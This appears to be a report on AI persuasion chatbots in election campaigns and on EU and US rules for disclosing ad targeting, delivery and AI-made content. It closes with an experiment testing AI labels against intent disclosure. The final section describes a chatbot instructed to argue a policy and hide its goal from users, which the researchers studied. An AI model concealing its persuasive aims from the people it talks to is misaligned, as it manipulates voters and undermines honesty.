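American campaigns mostly use persuasive chatbots by text message. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text more than a million voters in support of Chris Taylor. The texts led to more than 10,000 AI conversations in under three weeks, Deseret News reported. Taylor won easily, but her win isn't evidence that the chatbot helped. Her campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it couldn't control what outside groups did. Voters could therefore have discussed Taylor's record at length with software that her campaign had not instructed.

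In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports that by July the firm Convos had roughly half of the more than 100 campaigns it hoped to work with in 2026. Another firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held more than 20,000 conversations. A Republican strategist told Javaid that a human almost always writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone answers. Firms said their clients were reluctant to go public, so the number of campaigns using these services is hard to know.

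CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns use such chatbots to record voters' concerns and sometimes to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used one, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

Few voters talk to these chatbots for long. Vector put the reply rate at 5% to 10% and said that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. That is 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 people contacted. In the experiments, by contrast, researchers paid people to take part. The effects also faded: when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that texts people in the week before an election would lose less of the effect by election day, but it would still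 need them to reply.

Software can also shape a sponsor's instruction before any conversation starts. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns use a service called Aaru, which creates simulated voters and predicts how real voters might respond to an ad. If the candidate told the chatbot to stress commuting costs because simulated voters had responded well to that argument, even the campaign's part of Maria's exchange would have started with a model's prediction.

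### What AI companies allow

OpenAI bans most of what these texting services do. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids using OpenAI's services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, run public-facing campaign chatbots or decide which voter should receive which message. Individualised messages break the rules even if a person reviews each one first. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to analyse data, brainstorm slogans or edit a speech that a person will deliver.

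OpenAI began showing ads in some of its products in 2026 but does not accept political ones. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that rule in October, shortly before the midterms. It also states that OpenAI designs ChatGPT not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge users. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets a goal of accurate and balanced political answers. These commitments concern how the companies train their own models. A user who asks ChatGPT about the fuel tax has no sponsor to hold responsible for a slanted answer, so the company's own conduct matters more.

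Other companies' rules vary. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Anthropic's election-related bans were similar in range to OpenAI's and that the search company Perplexity banned use for political campaigns. xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy. The rules for Meta's downloadable Llama models ban disinformation, but Bernard lists no ban on campaigning.

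A company can suspend an account that breaks its rules, but it has much less control over a model that someone has downloaded. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 that such a model can be persuasive. They added a second model to choose the replies of a small version of Llama, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9 and matched or beat the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Javaid's report does not name the models behind Convos or Vector, so it does not show whose rules apply to the texts they send voters.

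## Laws that require disclosure of targeting and delivery

A law can require every sponsor and platform to explain how a political ad reached its audience, whereas an AI company's rules on political use bind only its own customers, and the company can change them. The most detailed law of this kind is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

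The regulation's introduction acknowledges that delivery can diverge from targeting, calling delivery algorithms opaque and warning that their effect "can differ from what the sponsors" intended. It also says that platforms deliver ads partly based on the ads' content, as Ali and colleagues had found with the Sanders and Trump ads. The binding articles reflect these points less than the introduction would suggest.

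### Separate definitions, joint disclosure

Article 3 defines targeting and ad delivery separately. *Targeting techniques* use personal data to address an ad only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. *Ad-delivery techniques* use personal data automatically to increase an ad's "circulation, reach or visibility", and must also be able to deliver the ad only to a specific person or group. The law therefore also distinguishes a candidate's decision to limit the fuel-tax ad to men from software that shows an untargeted ad mostly to men.

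The second definition seems to apply even when a sponsor picks "Traffic", which asks for clicks. A platform might argue that its predictions then serve to increase clicks, not reach or visibility, but this argument looks weak because the introduction describes ad delivery as "a wide range of optimisation techniques", and an ad that wins more auctions is more visible.

The regulation again combines targeting and ad delivery in the disclosures it requires for the public. Under Article 11, every political ad needs a label with the sponsor's name, any election or law it concerns and, where applicable, a statement that the ad "has been subject to targeting or ad-delivery techniques". Article 12 requires a longer transparency notice, which repeats the statement with the same "or". The statement would be equally true of an ad from a candidate who excluded all women and an ad from one who excluded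 nobody and let the platform choose who saw it. It would be true of practically every political ad on any platform that uses personal data to run its ad auctions.

### The explanations in Article 19

The notice must also include a list of explanations from Article 19, and these go further:

| What the notice must explain | Targeting | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and main parameters of the techniques used | Yes | Yes |
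| The groups targeted, and the parameters that determined who received the ad | Yes | Arguably |
| The categories of personal data used | Yes | Yes |
| The targeting goals, and the reasons for choosing the parameters | Yes | No |
| "Meaningful information" on the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| The number of people who received the ad | Total only | Total only |

Article 19 is unusual in requiring sponsors to give reasons for their targeting. A sponsor who aimed an ad at fans of a certain musician would have to explain the choice, whereas Meta's Ad Targeting dataset records the settings a sponsor entered but not the reasons for them. The duty is easier to satisfy when the settings are broad. A candidate who puts a pickup truck in an ad's picture, expecting men to click, could leave the ad open to everyone and truthfully write "to reach all voters". The candidate would not have to explain the picture,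 because it is not a targeting parameter.

The explanations come from the *controllers*, privacy law's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to the regulation's introduction, sponsors and the companies that carry their ads will regularly be joint controllers, since the sponsor sets the targeting and the company processes data when it displays the ad. But the notice does not have to show whether each explanation came from the sponsor or the platform, so readers may not know whose reasons they are reading.

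Controllers must also publish the results of a yearly risk assessment and a general policy on their use of these techniques. A voter could learn from those documents that a platform predicts clicks, but probably not how the predictions affected the delivery of the candidate's ad.

### The official template

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) sets the format of the label and the notice. A video ad, for instance, must either show its label throughout or fill the screen with it for at least three seconds at the start or end. If it uses the second option, it must also keep the sponsor's name and a link to the notice visible throughout.

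The templates for the label and the notice each cover targeting and delivery together. In the German edition, the European Commission's *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2025/1410 der Kommission* (2025), the label has a single line that translates as "using targeting and/or ad delivery based on personal data". The notice has one heading, one statement and one set of explanation boxes for both techniques. Publishers may use similar wording on the label, so they could write "using ad delivery" when the sponsor did no targeting, but the template does not require this.

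The template also leaves out some information about an ad's audience. Article 19 requires the number of individuals who received the ad, but the template asks for the total number of views. If 10,000 people each see an ad three times, the notice will show 30,000 views. The regulation's introduction mentions the geographical distribution of an ad's audience as part of the ad's reach, but the template has no box for it. A platform could volunteer the audience's age and gender in a box for other useful information.

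A notice from October 2025 is an example of one box serving both purposes. *EU TTPA Transparency Notice Template* (2025), published by the Greek business news site Capital.gr and titled with the regulation's usual abbreviation, covers an Instagram campaign about a common minimum age for access to online services. Meta paid €57,375 for the print and online ads. It had stopped carrying political ads on its own services in the EU two weeks before this run of the campaign began, but it could still buy them elsewhere.

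In the box for targeting goals, Capital.gr described delivery, saying it would spread the impressions evenly over the campaign and aim for high visibility. For the groups targeted, it listed everyone who visited two of its sites during the campaign. It reported 1,291,310 impressions from an earlier run and 3,731 clicks, and declared that it had used no personal data and no AI. Visitors to a business news site are probably not representative of Greek adults, but the notice gives no breakdown of its audience. The box on how to report a non-compliant ad still contained the template's instructions.

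The Greek campaign also shows that the duty to explain targeting and delivery depends on the use of personal data. An ad on a motoring website might reach an audience that is 80% men without anyone processing visitors' personal data. Under the definitions in Article 3, neither the sponsor nor the website would have used targeting or ad-delivery techniques, so they would not have to give readers any of the explanations.

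### Consent and political profiling

Article 18 allows sponsors and platforms to use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. A campaign that uploaded a public voter file, as Ali and colleagues did in North Carolina, would break this rule. People who refuse consent must be able to use an equivalent service without political ads.

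The article also bans profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. According to the introduction, the ban covers opinions inferred from other data, whatever the category is called. That might make some delivery skew illegal. Facebook's software showed the Sanders ad mostly to Democrats, possibly by relying on signs of their politics. But a system that only estimates the chance of a click doesn't have to label anyone a Democrat, and it is hard to tell from the regulation whether such an estimate counts as political profiling.

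The regulation leaves guidance on these questions to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators. The board's guidelines on targeting and delivery were at an early stage of drafting in March 2026, more than five months after the rules began to apply, according to its report on a public consultation (EDPB, 2026).

### Applying the rules to an ad seen by 65% men

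Suppose the candidate runs the fuel-tax ad in an EU country, on a platform that still sells political ads, and 65% of the people who see it are men. Any of the three campaigns compared earlier could have produced this result, with 100,000 people eligible and 10,000 reached. The settings below are invented, and each person sees the ad once.

| Eligible audience | Groups targeted, according to the notice | Views in the notice | Men's share in the notice |
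|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 men, 35,000 women | People interested in pickup trucks | 10,000 | Not given |
| 50,000 men, 50,000 women | All adults | 10,000 | Not given |
| 35,000 men, 65,000 women | People interested in childcare | 10,000 | Not given |

The notice would give a reader more information about the candidate's choices, including the stated reasons for them, than the Ad Library gives for an American ad. But it would not show that men made up 65% of the audience for the ad open to all adults. The Ad Library includes that percentage but not the targeting settings, so someone with both records could at least spot the skew in that campaign.

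Under the consent rule, the imbalance could also come from a difference in consent rates between men and women, which the template has no box for. Suppose the platform has equal numbers of men and women in the district, and 26% of the men but 14% of the women allow it to use their data for political ads. Men then make up 26 ÷ (26 + 14), or 65%, of the people who can receive such an ad. The audience will be 65% men even if the candidate selects every adult and the software delivers the ad evenly.

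### What a reporter can request

Article 20 gives reporters a better option than the public notice. Journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups, election observers and political actors can ask controllers for "the information referred to in Article 19" free of charge, as long as they are independent of commercial interests. Among other things, Article 19 requires controllers to keep records of the techniques used, including "the relevant mechanisms and parameters".

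Article 20 seems to cover those records. If so, a reporter or a rival candidate could find out whether the candidate had chosen "Traffic" or "Reach", which neither the Ad Library nor Meta's Ad Targeting dataset includes. The reporter could not demand the men's share of the audience, because Article 19 does not require anyone to record it.

### When software writes the message

Both definitions in Article 3 cover who receives an ad but not its wording. How the regulation applies to tailored wording therefore depends on what counts as one ad, and Article 3 defines a political advertisement only as "an instance of political advertising".

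The fuel-tax ad has two versions, A about pickup trucks and B about the school run. If A and B are separate ads, software that uses personal data to show B mostly to women is delivering an ad to a group, and each version needs its own notice. If they are two wordings of a single ad, everyone in the audience received that ad, and the choice of wording falls outside both definitions. Treating them as separate ads fits the regulation better, because it defines political advertising as spreading a message, and A and B are different messages. A platform that puts several texts in one ad would have practical reasons to treat them as one.

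If every wording counts as an ad, a message that a language model writes for Maria, the nurse who texted with the campaign's chatbot, would be an ad addressed to one person. Tailoring would then, oddly, be the narrowest possible form of targeting. The campaign's texting firm might have to give Maria a separate notice for every reply, each with a target group of one, and would have to keep all the notices for seven years.

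The regulation mentions the choice of messages in Article 18(3), which exempts parties and non-profit groups when they write to their members, former members and subscribers. They lose the exemption if they use personal data to target people or to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive". A party that emails the same newsletter to its whole list is exempt, but it probably loses the exemption if it has a language model rewrite the newsletter for each subscriber based on their age and past donations. A lawyer for the party might argue that the exemption still applies because the clause says "and", while the party selected only the messages and not the recipients.

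The required information on AI has a similar limit, because it covers only AI used to target or deliver the ad. A campaign that had a language model write every word but picked the recipients by hand could truthfully report that it used no AI for targeting or delivery. A different law, the EU's AI Act, covers labels on AI-made content.

### Whether a campaign's chatbot is political advertising

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern chatbots. That is mostly right for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, but it seems too broad for a chatbot that a campaign runs. Article 3 defines political advertising as preparing or spreading a message "by any means" on behalf of a political actor, whether through a service that people normally pay for or in-house. A chatbot that a candidate has instructed to argue against the fuel tax appears to fit this definition.

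The candidate's duties then depend on who operates the chatbot:

| Who operates it | Label and notice | Rules on targeting and delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign itself | No, if nobody sells a publishing service | Yes, if it targets or delivers online with personal data |
| A firm the campaign pays | Yes | The same, if its messages count as "online" |
| An AI company that no sponsor pays | Usually no | Usually no |

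The exception for campaigns that operate their own chatbots comes from the regulation's treatment of in-house work. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) explains that the labelling rules don't apply without a publishing service, but the rules on targeting and delivery still do. The civil liberties group Liberties (2025) told the Commission that this part of the draft was unclear. The Commission published the final version, *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full.

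A campaign that hires a texting firm would therefore have to label its messages, while one whose own staff build a chatbot might not. The labelling rules would apply even though the firm sends texts, because the introduction exempts messaging services and phone calls only if "no political advertising service is involved", and the firm sells such a service. But the chapter on targeting covers only "online" political advertising, and Article 3 does not define the word. A chat in an app is surely online, but an ordinary text message might not be.

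The regulation normally doesn't cover an AI company whose chatbot answers a voter's question about the fuel tax, because no political actor has asked the company to spread a message. The company could still be covered if it designed the answers to influence a vote or a law. For example, if it secretly told its chatbot to argue against a bill on AI, that would look like in-house political advertising. But a slanted answer is not enough, because the regulation's introduction warns against inferring such a design only from a message's effects. The regulation also excludes online intermediaries, such as a site hosting a user's post, when nobody pays them for the specific message. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it probably isn't an intermediary.

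The company that built the model behind a campaign's chatbot would probably have no duties either. The regulation exempts "purely ancillary services", such as computer services, if they have no direct influence on the content. A developer's training does influence the content, and some models produce more persuasive arguments than others from the same prompt. But the draft guidance says that ancillary providers typically include those who don't know they are contributing to political advertising, as would often be true of a developer.

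If the candidate hired a texting firm and all the rules applied, Maria could learn who sponsored the texts, what they cost, what kinds of data the campaign used to select her and whether AI helped with the selection. She would not learn what the campaign had instructed the chatbot to do, or whether the promise to repair the hospital road came from the campaign's folder. The instructions would tell her more than the data disclosures about how the chatbot tried to persuade her, because instructions mattered more than personal data in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

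### What the Commission could add

The Commission can close part of the gap without a new law. Article 19(5) allows it to add items to the Article 19 list in response to new technology, research or market practices. Article 12(6) allows it to add items to the notice if people need them to understand an ad's wider context and aims. The Commission could use these powers to require disclosure of the age and gender of the people reached, or separate statements for targeting and delivery. It could perhaps require a summary of a chatbot's instructions. It could not use these powers to change the definitions or bring unpaid chatbots within the law.

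National governments can't fill the gap themselves, because Article 4 bars them from keeping or introducing different transparency rules for political ads. According to the introduction, this includes stricter rules. If France wanted every notice to state what share of the audience was male, it would have to persuade the Commission.

The European Commission has so far focused on implementing the existing rules. Its summary of that work, *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, lists two implementing acts, the guidelines and a pilot archive, but no new items for the notice. It also explains that when a sponsor uses "targeting or ad delivery techniques", the ad must indicate "the specific audience which is being targeted". If the delivery software alone narrowed the audience, there would be no targeted audience to indicate. Commissioner Michael McGrath hosted a meeting on 4 November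 2026 to review early experience with the law, according to the Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

### Meta and Google leave the market

These rules have hardly been tested on the largest platforms, because Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU. Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and the law's restrictions on how advertisers can reach their audiences.

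The complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, given how late the guidance came. The disclosures alone seem unlikely to have driven Meta out, since it already held most of the information and published some of it in the Ad Library. The consent rule would have been a greater burden, because it limited data-driven political ads to people who had opted in. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, argues that lawmakers went too far when they added targeting rules to a law that should have been mainly about transparency. It suggests that the platforms would probably have stayed under a narrower law.

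The same article argues that the ban hurt Germany's centrist parties most. Political actors there spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. The AfD's share of spending understates its reach because its ads were cheap to deliver. But at the 2021 prices that Bär and colleagues found, 2.75% of the money would still buy only about 4.4% of the impressions.

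So the AfD had less paid reach to lose. The article suggests that the end of paid political ads "probably helped shape the result" of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures can't establish that, because they don't show how many votes the ads had been winning.

Some political ads still get past Meta's ban. Besides the Dutch ads mentioned earlier, Who Targets Me found a few hundred in Germany that mentioned the main parties, though few came from official campaigns. Political ads that get through because Meta's systems classified them as commercial will presumably lack the label and the notice, so the public may know less about them than it would have before the regulation.

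### The European archive and enforcement

Article 13 requires the Commission to run the European repository, a public archive of all online political ads in the EU. The repository will keep each ad and its notice for seven years after the ad last appeared. Very large platforms must give access to their own records through it, and other online publishers must submit each ad within 72 hours of first publishing it.

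*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) lists what the archive will contain: the items in the notice template, information that identifies the ad, a permanent link where there is one, and the language of the record. It adds no separate field for delivery, so the template's "and/or" will carry over to the archive. The list uses "advertisement(s)" throughout, which might allow a publisher to file several versions of an ad under one record, as Meta does when one ad contains several texts.

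The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot version of the repository opened on 12 October 2026 for voluntary use. The Commission has not yet announced when the first full version will start. According to the draft guidance, publishers' duties to the repository begin only once it is running.

National authorities handle most of the enforcement and can fine a sponsor or publisher up to 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover for breaking the labelling rules. Privacy regulators enforce the rules on targeting and delivery, with fines up to the maximum under the EU's general privacy law. Governments had until 10 January 2026 to send the Commission their rules on penalties. According to Liberties, which was monitoring Hungary's compliance, the country's justice ministry confirmed that month that it had neither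 designated an authority nor established penalties.

Liberties also found that paid political messages in influencers' ordinary posts did not trigger the duty to archive them. The draft guidance counts paid influencers as publishers covered by the regulation. But a platform is exempt if it receives no money for the specific post, so whether the post is recorded depends on the influencer.

### The Digital Services Act

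The EU's older Digital Services Act covers all online ads. Its Article 26 requires platforms to give each viewer meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see the ad. Both the sponsor's settings and the platform's predictions fit that description, so a platform can combine them in one explanation.

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act separates targeting from delivery somewhat better. It requires very large platforms to keep a public archive recording whether an ad was meant for particular groups, which parameters included or excluded people, and how many people it reached in total. Where the sponsor targeted a group, the platform must also give the number reached in that group, by country. These totals still don't reveal skewed delivery within the group. If a candidate targets all adults and the platform shows the ad mostly to men, the archive gives only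 the number of adults reached. The act requires platforms to keep an ad in the archive for only one year after it last appears, compared with seven under the political ads regulation.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act, partly because of its ad archive. The archive lacked information such as the content of ads and who had paid for them, and it took too long to return results. These faults were more basic than a failure to separate targeting from delivery.

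In October 2026, a broader assessment, the European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), concluded that the act had not yet made clear whether large platforms' measures against harm from their ad systems work. In November, The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking researchers, journalists and platforms for advice on technical guidelines for the archives. Those guidelines might call for a breakdown of the people reached, which the act does not explicitly require.

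### Washington State

Washington State comes closer to requiring disclosure of both targeting and delivery. Its campaign finance rules require companies that sell political ads to show certain records to anyone who asks. For digital ads, these records include demographic information, such as age and gender, about the audiences "targeted and reached", as far as the company collects it in its ordinary business.

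A reporter in Seattle could in principle learn that men made up half of the people targeted by the campaign open to 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and 65% of the people it reached. These shares are t(g) and d(g) in the formula given earlier, so the reporter could measure the skew but not find its cause. A company might instead describe the targeted audience only by the setting "all genders", and the reporter would then have to estimate how many of the eligible people were men.

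In 2018 Google and Facebook responded to Washington's requirements by announcing that they would stop selling ads for the state's own elections, much as Google and Meta later responded to the EU's. Facebook continued to carry some of these ads, and it did not give people who asked for the records everything the law required. In 2022 a state judge found that Meta had intentionally broken the law 822 times and fined it about $24.7 million. Meta argued that the law violated its right to free speech, but an appeals court upheld the penalty in December 2024. The company then asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case.

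## Laws that require a label on AI-generated content

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also passed simpler rules about how an ad's content was made. Most require an *AI-identity label*, a notice that AI made the content or that the user is talking to an AI. Suppose the fuel-tax ad includes an AI-made video of the candidate's rival. A man who sees the label learns that AI made the video, but not whether he was shown the ad because the candidate aimed it at men or because Facebook's software predicted that he would click.

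### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides its duties between *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and *deployers*, who use those systems in their work. A *deepfake* is media made or altered with AI that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.

| Who has the duty | When it applies | What they must do | Main exception |
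|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The system talks directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | This is already obvious |
| Provider | The system generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Routine editing help |
| Deployer | It makes a deepfake | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Art and satire need only an unobtrusive notice |
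| Deployer | It publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | A person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Deployer | It uses emotion recognition or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Some police uses |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rule in the second row, which would give tools already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. It did not propose delaying the notice for chatbot users. The Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, and designed a label for AI-generated content.

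Under the exceptions, a campaign probably doesn't have to disclose that a language model wrote versions A and B of the fuel-tax ad if a campaign worker approves both. When Maria texted with the campaign's chatbot, the chatbot's provider would have had to make sure she knew she was dealing with an AI, unless that was obvious. The duty to disclose AI-written text covers only published text, and a private reply to one voter hardly counts as published.

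The rule in the last row comes closest to requiring disclosure of how a system treats an individual. A campaign whose phone bot analyzed Maria's voice for anger would have to tell her that it was using emotion recognition. But the act limits emotion recognition to systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so a chatbot could infer her mood from the wording of her texts without any notice. The notice about the phone bot would not have to explain how the bot used its inference about her mood.

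Another part of the act classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk and requires risk assessments and logs for them. The logs might record some of what a chatbot did, but voters would not see them. The Commission has proposed delaying these requirements until as late as December 2027.

### State laws in the United States

Counts of US state laws vary with the date and with what is included. The Express Tribune (2026) cited the advocacy group Public Citizen's count of 28 states with laws on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure rather than ban the content. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, put the total above 30 by June 2026 and described disclaimers as the most common kind of rule. In October, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) counted 30 states that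 require some sort of disclaimer.

Florida's law is fairly typical. It applies when a political ad uses generative AI to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. The ad must include the words "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)". Michigan's disclaimer for deceptive media is more useful to viewers because it states that the item "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur".

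This focus on invented scenes matches voters' objections. Greenwood reports a poll in which 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, that showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. A label at least gives viewers who notice it a reason to doubt such a scene.

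But because of the same focus, these laws don't cover most tailoring. Versions A and B don't attribute to anyone words they didn't say, so under a law like Florida's the candidate could have a language model write both and send A to men and B to women without labeling either. If the ad did contain a fake video of a rival, everyone who received it would see the same label, regardless of why it was sent to them.

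Some state laws are partial exceptions because they depend on a person's purpose. KEYT reports that in 2019 Texas made it a crime to create and spread a deepfake video within 30 days of an election if the maker meant to deceive people and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Florida's law also considers intent. In both states, though, the relevant purpose is to deceive or do harm. A prosecutor might have to prove that purpose, but viewers don't get an explanation of it, and neither law addresses why a sponsor chose an audience.

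Since 2019, California has separately banned using a bot to communicate with someone online while misleading them about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. A Californian in Maria's position might get that notice if she chatted with the campaign on a website, but the law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it may not cover text messages.

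### Federal proposals

No federal rule requires a disclaimer when a political ad uses AI. The Federal Election Commission declined to write one in September 2024 and instead said that an existing ban on impersonating another campaign applies regardless of the technology used. In the summer of 2024, the Federal Communications Commission had proposed that broadcasters ask advertisers whether their political ads contained AI-generated content and announce the answer.

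In 2024, U.S. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would require a disclaimer on political ads substantially generated by AI. Klobuchar and Josh Hawley sponsored a stricter bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates. These proposals concern what an ad contains, so a campaign that used software to match truthful messages to voters would not have to disclose doing so.

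### Court rulings on state laws

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, brought the best-known challenge to a state law. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California passed several laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive election content with malice. It allowed parody only with a label, in letters at least as large as the biggest text in the video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, noting that a label of that size would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video. He struck the law down in August 2025, ruling that it violated the right to free speech. That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label some deceptive content.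 He ruled that it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

A third California law, AB 2355, which was not part of the case, requires campaign committees to add a short notice to ads that AI generated or substantially altered. The notice resembles the "paid for by" line that American courts have long accepted, so it seems more likely to survive than a ban on content or a label that covers a joke.

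Challenges elsewhere have had mixed success. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota denied a request by Kohls and a state legislator to block the state's ban on election deepfakes, mainly because Kohls lacked standing to sue and the legislator had waited too long. The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech.

The California case could also matter for laws that would require more than a label. A state law requiring campaigns to publish their chatbots' instructions would compel much more speech than a one-line notice does, and campaigns would probably challenge it.

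### Labels on Meta's services and YouTube

Platforms can require labels without facing that challenge. In July 2026 Meta changed its labels for ads made or edited with generative AI, including some of its own tools and outside ones such as Photoshop. According to *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (Hutchinson, 2026), the information is now in a panel called "About this ad", which users open from a three-dot menu. Someone scrolling past the fuel-tax ad would have to open that menu to find it.

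The label is still required only for content that AI made or edited, so an ad with text and photos by a person would not need one, even if Meta used ranking models to choose who saw it.

On 2 December 2026, Facebook also began limiting the reach of ordinary posts containing realistic AI-generated images, video or audio that their creators have not labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). It removes these posts from recommendations until the creator labels them or wins a review, and it can restrict a whole Page for repeated failures to label. It also replaced its AI Creator label with one that reads "AI-generated Page".

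Facebook's notice that it has limited a post's reach is an unusual case of a platform disclosing one of its own delivery decisions. A campaign could learn from the notice why an unlabelled video reached few people. But the notice goes only to the creator and covers only this reason for low reach.

YouTube's label reads "Altered or synthetic content" and means that someone significantly edited or digitally generated the sound or visuals. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the label on a video from a parody channel that portrays politicians as children. Senator John Cornyn posted a more sophisticated AI-made attack on Wesley Hunt, a rival in the Texas Republican primary, without disclosure.

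### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI-made ads that researchers identified in the midterms had no disclaimer. The main figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. They differ because the group updated its total during the campaign.

| Release | AI-made ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
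| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The May figures are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures are from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). On 6 October, Franz and Ridout (2026) still used the September total in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. On 15 October, the Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) raised the total to $137 million, which covered spending through 11 October. After the election, Deck (2026) reported $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

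The share of ads with disclaimers fell more sharply than the table suggests. About 51 of the 164 ads in September had one, compared with about 59 of the 220 in October. If the group only added ads to its list, then roughly 8 to 10 of the 56 new ones were labelled, or about one in six. Spending per ad was also higher on average for unlabelled ads, which made up 69% of the ads in September but 78% of the spending.

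None of this measures how many campaigns broke the law. Many of the ads ran where no rule applied, and a campaign that replaces stock footage of a handshake with an AI version would not need a label under a law like Florida's. Measuring compliance would require checking each ad against the law of every state where it ran.

The true share of ads without a disclaimer may well be higher than 73%. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the visuals. This approach easily finds ads with disclaimers but can miss subtle ads without them. The group calls its totals an undercount.

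Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and made up 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, who helps lead the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters respond more favourably to such ads because the party's leaders have supported AI. The count covers ads on television, streaming services and digital platforms, so it excludes text conversations with chatbots. The coders could also easily miss an ad in which only the wording was AI-generated.

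### Testing a label against an intent disclosure

Labels could still be worthwhile if they made people more careful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether labels on persuasive chatbots do this from 26 to 31 July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They compared a label that identifies the chatbot as AI with an *intent disclosure*, which tells people what the system has been instructed to achieve and how.

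The 1,500 participants were British adults. Each gave an opinion on one of 60 policies, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". It ran on a single OpenAI model, with the instructions that had worked best in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

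The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw no disclosure. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. The third saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot's server received no information about a person's group, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments to the disclosure.

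| Disclosure | People | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI-identity label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

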